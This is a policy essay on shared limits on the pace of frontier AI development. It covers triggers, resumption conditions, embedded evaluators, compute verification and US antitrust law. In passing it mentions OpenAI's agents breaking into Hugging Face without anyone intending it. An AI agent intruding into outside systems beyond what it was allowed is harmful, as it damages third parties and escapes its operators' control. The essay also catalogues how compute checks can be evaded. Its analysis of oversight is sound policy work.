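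Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard that can be. Under its safety policy, one mark of a "highly capable" model is that automated research doubles the pace of AI progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

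METR's own measurements would not have settled the matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Suppose a shared limit were to start when this rate doubled. The limit would not have started under a rule that used the best estimate, because 1.9 is below 2, or under a rule that required strong evidence of a doubling, because the interval begins at 1.5. It would have started under a rule that applied the limit unless the evidence ruled out a doubling, because the interval extends to 2.8. The parties therefore need to agree on the test, the method of analysis and the burden of proof before any of them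 knows whether it has reached the threshold.

A shared trigger also makes false alarms more disruptive, because one failed test stops every developer. Suppose five developers each test three models a year, and one of the 15 is dangerous. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe ones, it will cause an average of 0.9 justified pauses and 0.7 unjustified ones a year. Requiring a second, equally accurate and independent test to confirm each failure would cut unjustified pauses to about one every 29 years, but would raise the share of dangerous models missed from 10 to 19 per cent. A good compromise is to stop only the developer concerned after one failed test, and to stop the others if the second test confirms the result.

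### What ends it

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming work stricter than the one for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. One reason is that a model can pass a retest by luck. A model that fails a test half the time has an 88 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so the adjudicator should count every attempt.

The condition for resuming also has to be measurable. Parekh reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. A company acting alone can leave such a condition vague because it answers only to itself. If rivals shared a pause with a condition that vague, the developer with the most to gain from restarting would be the first to decide that its classifiers had improved enough.

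If people can't agree whether a limit is still necessary, the default determines whether it stays in force. A general limit on pace should end automatically, perhaps after six months, unless the adjudicator finds that further delay would reduce the risk by enough to outweigh its disadvantages. Otherwise a restraint on competition could continue after it was no longer needed, just because no one had the authority to end it. The default should be the opposite for a particular model that has failed a confirmed test, and that model should stay out of use until it passes.

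Developers can also make a pause less costly by preparing for one. The scheme recommends planning other projects for chips that a pause would leave idle, and not promising customers a release date.

### Who decides

A developer that decides for itself whether it has met a condition has a stake in the answer. If all the developers vote, the majority can use the rule against one rival, and the vote brings competitors together to discuss how fast each may go. An auditor knows the evidence but would often be ruling on its own tests. A regulator has democratic authority but may lack expertise or be under pressure to favour the industry.

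Dividing the work is safer. Evaluators can report the facts, a small panel with no stake in any developer can apply the rule to those facts, and a court or regulator can hear appeals. Each stage needs a deadline, because a dispute over whether to delay a model for 60 days could otherwise last as long as the delay. The panel's decision should stand while an appeal is pending.

The public should be able to read the rules too. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know how the government planned to vet frontier models before release. Without knowing the rules, outsiders cannot tell a strict decision from a favour. Amodei wants the law to define an administrative process for blocking models, so that officials cannot block them arbitrarily and in secret.

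### Breaches and exits

Courts will often make a company that breaks a contract pay damages instead of forcing it to perform, so a developer might choose to pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett propose large penalties tied to revenue. They also suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a developer that ignored one. If each developer paid a deposit to a neutral body at the start, nobody would have to sue for the money. Developers that own their chips could also lose part of the resource being rationed, as happens in Formula One.

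The terms should set a lower penalty for a breach that a developer reports itself. If a hidden breach has a 60 per cent chance of being discovered, and the developer loses 20 units when it is, the expected loss from hiding it is 12. A penalty below 12 for promptly reported breaches therefore leaves the developer better off reporting, at least when the breach was an accident that brought no profit. Such accidents are likely, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

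An AI agreement's exit clause should also state that suspending a withdrawal cancels the notice, so a party that later decides to leave must give full notice again. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of its notice remained.

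A developer that wants to leave should have to give notice, and the notice period should be longer than the time it takes to detect cheating, so that the other parties can find out whether it has already cheated. It should keep to the limit and admit inspectors during that period. The parties could allow early exit only after named events, such as an outsider's model coming within an agreed margin of their own models' capabilities. If everyone expects a developer to leave next year, the agreement has the same weakness as a one-off pause with a fixed end.

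### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compares them to American bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks for years at a time. The law entitles examiners to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order changes and impose fines. Since 2004, the law has also barred senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised for a year after leaving their agency.

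Even these powers do not guarantee that faults are corrected. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had found many of the faults but had not made the bank correct them quickly enough.

Anthropic's version gives outsiders a similar view of the company without the powers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

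EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six employees have company equipment, desks, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls within those categories.

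On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had started the work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the new access, and spent 11 weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

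Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and list the important ones. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

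Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small, has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, and an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

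The staff shortage is the easiest of these faults to fix. Sustaining METR's level of effort at five frontier developers would take about a dozen people, and even several times that number would cost little compared with a training run. Independence is harder, because few people outside the industry's social circle have the expertise. Evaluators' authority has to come from a law or from a contract the developer cannot cancel at will. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

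Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks evaluators cannot yet verify much about the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled way to measure it and companies seldom make claims precise enough to test. This is a strong objection to a trigger or release condition that depends on how safe a model is. It matters less for a rule such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. An evaluator with access to usage logs can find out, probably within days, whether anyone used the new model for capabilities research during the wait. The difficult cases would be jobs that staff had labelled as safety or security work, which the rule permits.

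### Records, power meters and chips

Evaluators rely partly on what employees tell them, so evidence from machines helps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale computing. Some use features inside the chips, some use devices attached from outside, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Several layers are better than one because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three independent checks each catch a breach 60 per cent of the time, all three miss it only about 6 per cent of the time.

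The simplest place to start checking is the developer's records of computing use. The software that manages a large cluster records which job used which chips and for how long. An auditor can add up these records and compare the total with the developer's chip purchases and electricity bills. A dishonest developer could still label a training run as computing done to serve customers.

To catch this, the auditor can rerun randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work and check whether the results match. If a developer has disguised 300 pieces of a training run and the auditor repeats 1 per cent of all the work, the chance of missing every disguised piece is about 5 per cent. If the developer has disguised only 30 pieces, the chance is 74 per cent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding large breaches than small ones.

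Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips and check them against the declared total. Satellites can spot a secret gigawatt-scale site while it is being built. Neither method reveals what the chips are doing. Power sensors help a little, since they show within hours that chips are working hard, but a small measurement error at a large site can hide a lot of computation. An error of one per cent at a one-gigawatt site is 10 megawatts, enough to run and cool about 7,000 H100s. In 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the total for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

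Devices that monitor the network can reveal more about what chips are being used for. Chips training a model together exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering customers' queries can work in small groups. But much of reinforcement learning consists of having a model answer questions and scoring the answers, so its traffic can look like that of a model answering customers' queries.

Chips could also produce a signed certificate of the work they have done. This would be fast and would disclose little to a human inspector. However, developers already own millions of chips, and an agreement would have to deal with chips that lack this feature or that their owners have tampered with. On-chip reporting therefore suits a limit that starts in a few years better than one that starts now.

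The speeds in this table are rough estimates, based on how often each method could produce evidence.

| Method | What it detects | Likely detection lag | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Forbidden uses of a model inside the company; skipped tests | Days to a few months | Work that staff conceal, mislabel or give to a contractor |
| Computing records | Large training runs; total research compute | Until the next audit, often one to three months | False labels; undeclared machines |
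| Repeating samples of work | False records | Days to weeks after sampling | Small breaches |
| Site visits and satellites | Undeclared chips and buildings | Until the next visit; months for construction | The purpose of the computing; many small sites |
| Power and network sensors | Sudden increases in use; many chips training together | Hours to days | Small runs; training that resembles customer service |
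| Reports from chips | The work each chip has done | Hours to days, once the technology is ready | Older chips, tampered chips and those outside the system |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate deception | Unpredictable, possibly months | Secrets known to a few loyal employees |

None of these machines can detect a better algorithm. If a researcher finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, a power meter won't reveal it, and the researcher hasn't broken a limit on compute. The parties can learn of such an advance only from evaluators, whistleblowers or an unexpectedly good test result, and they then have to lower the cap. A limit on compute therefore still needs capability tests.

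Checking limits on internal use depends almost entirely on evaluators and records, because the same chips, power and network serve both customers and the company's own researchers. Evaluators must also examine the system that staff use, because testing only the model could miss the effect of the software around it, known as a harness. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that a harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

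### Why rivals should not check one another

An Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's computing records would learn which methods OpenAI was investing in and roughly when to expect its next model. Anthropic could then copy the methods, or the two companies could arrange their release dates so that neither had to hurry. A checker that sells no AI models has no use for this information.

Evidence that proves a developer has complied can also help its competitors. Anthropic said it made its November redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The checker should therefore tell the other parties only whether each developer has complied, has broken the limit, or has not given enough evidence to judge. This also avoids revealing who is close behind, since that knowledge can make a race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

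An organisation that checks several competing developers has to keep each one's secrets from the others. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that the organisation gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its output.

The checker also becomes an attractive target, since a thief who broke into its systems could learn about several developers at once. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. Where possible, the checker should examine records on the developer's premises and take away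 only its conclusions.

Evaluators' income also needs to be independent of any one developer. An evaluator that depends on one developer for most of its income may hesitate to report a breach. If it refuses all payment from developers, as METR did, it may struggle to hire enough people. All the parties could pay a fixed levy to a neutral body that appoints the evaluators and rotates them between companies.

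### How agreements fail

An assessor can often see trouble before anyone has broken a rule:

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The parties argue about the trigger after the event | Each side produces its own estimate, and all the estimates are close to the threshold |
| Nobody can measure the condition for resuming | The parties extend the limit repeatedly without new evidence, or one developer restarts and declares the problem solved |
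| A developer uses the trigger against its rivals | It raises alarms when it is behind, or just before a competitor's launch |
| Developers train their models to pass the test | Scores improve on the agreed tests but not on new ones |
| The developer tests one system and uses another | The system in use has newer parameters or different software from the one the evaluators saw |
| The checker has access but no authority | The same faults appear in one report after another |
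| The penalty is too low | The developer includes it in its budget |
| Everyone expects someone to leave | Developers stockpile chips, and their plans for investors assume large training runs soon after the notice period |

Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's parameters with that of the model in use, which can reveal whether the developer switched models. Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train a model for the test. Fixing the other failures requires changing the terms, which is much easier before the limit begins.

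The parties can test a draft by applying it to the Hugging Face attack. They would have to say whether the attack triggered the limit and, if so, whether it did when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion or days later, when OpenAI connected it with its own tests. They would also have to say which of Anthropic's and Google's models were similar enough to OpenAI's for the limit to cover them, and who could rule in August that OpenAI's new controls were good enough for training to resume. If the parties' lawyers disagree on any of these answers, the relevant clause needs rewriting.

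## Checking the agreement against United States antitrust law

Precise terms, outside checks and penalties make developers more likely to keep to a shared limit, but they also give anyone who sues the developers written proof that rivals made an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Justice Department and the states can enforce it, and customers who prove that a violation of the Act harmed them can recover three times their loss.

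### Agreement or parallel decisions

Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone, even if it copies its rivals. If Anthropic announces a 14-day wait and OpenAI independently decides to match it, neither has violated Section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, because companies in the same market often behave alike for their own reasons.

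An agreement doesn't need a signature. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to make competing cinemas charge a minimum price. The distributors did so, and the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each had known that the plan required the others to take part. An open essay inviting rivals to slow down together resembles that letter if the rivals then do what it proposes.

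Judges also look for conduct that would have hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. To justify a shared limit, its defenders have to show that no developer could slow down alone without seriously hurting its business. If several developers then slow down at once, a plaintiff can use the same evidence to argue that they must have agreed to.

Inviting rivals to collude is risky even if they ignore the invitation, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the invitation itself under a separate statute. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts whose chief executive had used a call with investors to tell the company's only rival how their price war could end.

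Asking the government for a rule is much safer. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors have been free to lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked for government support, so its signers have a strong claim to this protection. That protection would not cover developers that started applying a rule among themselves before Congress passed it.

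### Naked and ancillary restraints

If there is an agreement, the court has to choose a test. It judges most agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. It treats a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means condemning them without considering any justification. The Justice Department brings criminal charges for agreements in this second category, and executives can face up to ten years in prison. As Felstead explains, an agreement among competitors to limit the production, development or availability of their products is normally illegal per se, and a joint pause has that form.

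The main ground for keeping an agreement out of that category dates from *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel* (1898). Six makers of cast-iron pipe had divided up cities and rigged their bids elsewhere. They argued that their prices were reasonable and that they had only prevented ruinous competition. Judge William Howard Taft refused to decide how much competition was healthy and asked whether the restraint was ancillary, meaning that it served a larger lawful undertaking and went no further than that undertaking needed. For example, someone selling a bakery may promise not to open another next door, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the business. The pipe makers had no larger undertaking, so their agreement was a naked restraint.

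Suppose three developers set up a joint laboratory to test how well unreleased models can design biological weapons, and each test takes three weeks. The developers could argue that a promise not to release a model during its own test is ancillary to the laboratory's work. It would be much harder to argue this for a promise that all three will wait 60 days before using any new model, tested or not, because the laboratory could operate without it.

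In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed a limit on televised football set by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport. No college could appear on television more than six times in two years. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued because they wanted to sell more games. The Court said it would ordinarily condemn such a limit on output outright, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges cannot produce a football season without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA still lost because its plan raised prices, reduced the number of televised games and did nothing to make the competition on the field more even.

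The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA because football teams have to cooperate to produce games at all. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument, since OpenAI can train and sell a model without Anthropic's help. Their best argument would be that some safety work, such as testing how their agents interact, can only be done jointly.

The choice of test matters a great deal because plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court noted that they had lost nearly all such cases over 45 years because they could not prove substantial harm to competition. Under this test, the plaintiff must first prove that harm. The defendant must then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive measure would achieve the same benefit. Plaintiffs would find the first step easier than usual against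 a pause among the leading developers, because the pause would directly delay better products and customers would have few alternatives. The last step resembles the comparison with lighter measures such as compulsory testing, though the Court said that defendants need not choose the least restrictive option possible.

### Whether a court would hear safety as a defence

A shared limit is most likely to fail at the second step of the *Alston* test, because its benefit must be to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned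 that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. The Court also pointed out that the ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones.

*Alston* confirmed that approach. The NCAA limited what colleges could give athletes, including education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships and paid internships. It argued that its rules served a wider social purpose by preserving amateur sport. A unanimous Court struck down the limits on education-related benefits and said that anyone who wanted an exception for social purposes should ask Congress.

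Developers might reply that releasing an unsafe model would be unlawful anyway, so an agreement not to release one restrains no legitimate trade. Dress designers made a similar argument in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) to defend their joint boycott of shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that even if the copying was illegal, the designers could not enforce the law privately.

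The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, has been more receptive. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), chiropractors challenged an ethics rule that discouraged doctors from working with them. The court said the association could defend itself by proving that it had a sincere and reasonable concern for scientific patient care, that this concern was its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have been enough. The association did not prove all of this, so it lost. The ruling does not bind the California court that has the subscribers' case.

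Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any sale. He thinks a court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test. But the argument relies on the same kind of benefit that the engineers could not use, so although harm to outsiders is the best reason for a shared limit, it is close to useless as a defence under section 1.

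A stronger argument for developers is that a measure improves competition for their own customers. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help patients who could not easily compare quality. Buyers can seldom judge how safe a model is, so a common test with published results could help them choose. This argument supports shared testing and disclosure, but it gives little support to an agreement that every developer will improve its models more slowly.

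### Carmakers, coal and agreements to go slower

The government's suit against American carmakers is the closest precedent for a joint slowdown. In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of Los Angeles's smog to car exhaust. The carmakers began working on the problem together in 1953 through the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls without royalties. The arrangement looked responsible because the companies were pooling research on a common danger.

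In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had used the joint programme to avoid competing over pollution controls. No company would publicise an advance before the others, and all would install new equipment on the same date. The complaint described three agreed delays:

- In 1961 the companies put off fitting a device that captured crankcase fumes to cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have fitted it to the 1962 models and some were willing to.
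- In late 1962 and 1963 they delayed an improved version of the device.
- In early 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models.

That June, California approved four exhaust devices from independent suppliers, which triggered a legal requirement to fit such devices to the 1966 models. The carmakers then announced that they could equip those models with their own devices.

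The companies settled in September 1969 without admitting anything, and a judge approved the settlement the next month over objections from cities and states that wanted a public trial. The settlement barred the companies from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and restricted their exchange of unpublished technical information. They also had to license the relevant patents to anyone for free, and could no longer freely make joint statements to regulators about what was technically possible. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the agreement was illegal per se or whether the benefits of joint research could have justified it.

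A developer's lawyer would stress that the carmakers delayed protection from a hazard, whereas a shared limit on AI would delay the hazard itself. But the government's theory did not depend on that difference, because the alleged offence was an agreement among rivals on when technical improvements would reach the market. The case also shows that an agreement to cooperate on safety can become an agreement not to be safer than one's rivals. A shared limit should therefore leave every developer free to test more, wait longer and publish better safety methods than the others. Independent suppliers showed that the carmakers' delay was unnecessary, and an assessor should look for similar evidence from companies outside an AI agreement.

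In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut emissions faster than the federal government planned to require. The Justice Department investigated whether the companies had broken antitrust law, then closed the case in February 2020 without taking action. Companies are in a stronger position when they make commitments to a government than when they make them to one another, but they may still have to defend themselves.

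In *Texas v. BlackRock*, a group of states led by Texas is testing whether an environmental purpose can excuse cuts in output. The states sued the investment managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, alleging that the three had used their large shareholdings in competing coal companies to press for lower production and so raised the price of electricity. The states cited the managers' public climate pledges and membership in the same investors' climate initiative as evidence of coordination. The managers denied coordinating. The Justice Department and the FTC supported the states' legal theory in May 2025, and that August a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss most of the claims.

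The court decided only that the states' allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. The ruling is still a warning to AI developers, because public pledges made for a good cause helped a section 1 claim go forward. Plaintiffs would have a simpler case against developers that agreed on a pause, because those developers would be restricting their own output directly, whereas the alleged pressure in the coal case came from shareholders.

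### How the versions of a pause compare

Felstead applies section 1 of the Sherman Act to the versions of coordinated pausing, in which developers stop work on similar models when another developer's model fails a safety test. The antitrust risk grows as developers commit more firmly to pausing.

| Version | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | No | Little risk |
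| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Arguably, because one developer's failure stops the others | Easier to defend, but still resembles a joint restraint |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement with one another | Yes | Serious risk that a court condemns it outright |
| A statute requires the pause | No | Little risk from obeying the statute |

He points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also establish that the parties have agreed on one. If the parties removed these features to reduce the legal risk, nobody would have reason to trust the pause.

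A court could find that developers agreed with one another even if each signed only a separate contract with an auditor. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy manufacturers, one at a time, not to sell certain toys to discount warehouse clubs. Each was reluctant to give up the clubs' business unless its rivals did too, and the retailer assured each that the others were joining. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the manufacturers had in effect agreed with one another. A court could reason the same way about an auditor's contract with Google that takes effect only once OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the same terms.

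The legally safest version of the auditor scheme would make each developer's duties depend only on its own test results. Google would have to stop if its model failed, whatever happened to OpenAI's. The limit would no longer be shared, but the scheme would keep most of its protection when the danger comes from a fault in a single model. Having the auditor report only whether each company has complied would also avoid the separate antitrust problem of rivals exchanging release dates or research plans.

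A company's own charter can raise the same issues. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines OpenAI's promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI withdrew from the market. The promise is so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

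Other forms of cooperation, such as joint testing, reporting accidents to one another and developing technical standards, carry much less antitrust risk, but developers may still be too cautious about them. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests this may have been because they feared regulators. If so, legal uncertainty is discouraging tests that could find dangers before release.

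### The subscribers' lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, the class action of 18 September 2026 against four developers, raises these questions in court. The plaintiffs are three lawyers, Charles Buist, Nick Spetsas and Cheyenne Hunt, and a California resident, Christine Bullock, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. Stan reports that they seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

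The plaintiffs rely on public statements, not leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer and the other executives' endorsements as the acceptance. Altman made his remark about not waiting for an exemption two days after the essay. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the employees' statement in July.

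The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's remark as evidence that they went ahead anyway. Their use of the waiver request is the weakest part of their argument, because a company may ask whether a plan is lawful before it has agreed to anything. If courts regularly treated such questions as proof of guilt, companies would stop asking.

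Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes actual work among three rivals. But that work might have been on testing methods or security, which rivals can often share lawfully. To show an agreement on pace, the plaintiffs need to identify something the companies promised to do. An endorsement of "slowing down" without a date, a quantity or a condition looks more like a shared opinion, and Hassabis said at the time that the details still needed work.

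The companies also have other explanations for any slowdown so far. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training after their own security incidents, and Anthropic decided on its November delays alone. The plaintiffs would have to show that the alleged agreement, rather than one of these decisions, gave subscribers a worse product. They could win an injunction by proving that such harm was likely, but to recover damages they would have to prove a loss that had already happened.

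Those damages could be large. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month and a six-month slowdown makes the service worth 5 per cent less to them. They lose $60 million, which becomes $180 million in damages when tripled. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that an antitrust defendant cannot make its fellow conspirators contribute. A developer that joins an agreement therefore takes on liability for its partners' sales as well as its own.

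The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled safety through private agreements.

No court had tested the allegations when the suit became public. Defendants usually start by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge would then assume that the alleged facts were true and decide whether they plausibly described an agreement. A dismissal for lack of an agreement would not decide whether a signed limit was lawful. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages, which might support either side.

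### Guidance from the agencies

The quickest way to reduce the uncertainty is for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain how they would treat safety cooperation. They had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when the FTC voted to withdraw them as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, dissented. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work among AI developers. Felstead wants any new version to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

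Restoring the old guidance would not be enough to protect a pause among the leading developers. Its general "safety zone" covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 per cent of the market, and it excluded agreements that were illegal per se. Such a pause would have met neither condition. New guidance also would not bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

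Developers could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a specific proposal. Asking would also be useful because they would have to set out their terms in writing. In 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer within seven days about joint projects to fight Covid-19, so officials can act quickly. But the department can change its mind, and a favourable letter would not stop a suit like *Buist*.

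The administration's attitude is also discouraging. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect their market position.

Informal encouragement from officials would give developers little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could grant immunity. Signing an accord at the White House therefore does not protect developers that later agree on limits among themselves.

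### The dispute over an exemption

Congress could change the law, and Felstead suggests two models. The first is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses if the parties have notified the agencies. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. The second model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange warnings about attacks without breaching antitrust law. A similar law for AI would help developers report accidents to one another but would not cover a promise to slow down.

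An exemption is the only measure short of a legal mandate that would reliably stop private lawsuits. The objection is that companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Other senators disagree, and had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill at one stage of negotiations earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

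Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse, but they think properly structured safety talks can take place before the federal government acts. If the companies can already hold useful safety talks lawfully, they need an exemption only for the part of the agreement that restricts competition. That is a fair point about testing and sharing information, but it does not settle what to do about a pause of several months, which would be unlawful however the talks were structured.

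For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance or business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. A third thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law.

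In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court held that they had no antitrust immunity. The Court also recognised that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure prevents members who gain from restricting competition from biasing the outcome. The leading developers should therefore not hold a majority of the votes on an AI safety standard.

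The contributors disagreed about whether agencies should weigh safety. One thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably forbade agencies to weigh safety benefits against competitive harm, and worried that allowing this would let in every other fashionable social goal. Another supported an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope. The contributors are anonymous and the Chamber gives no tally, so their answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of what antitrust lawyers generally believe.

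Congress has already passed one exemption that might fit. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Federal officials supervise the meetings, and participants gain a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow production would be new and would require the president's support.

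### Making the limit a legal duty

Felstead considers a mandate from Congress the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop when their models crossed specified capability thresholds, a developer that obeyed would clearly not be conspiring with its rivals. One of the Chamber's contributors also preferred advance regulation to an exemption, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public.

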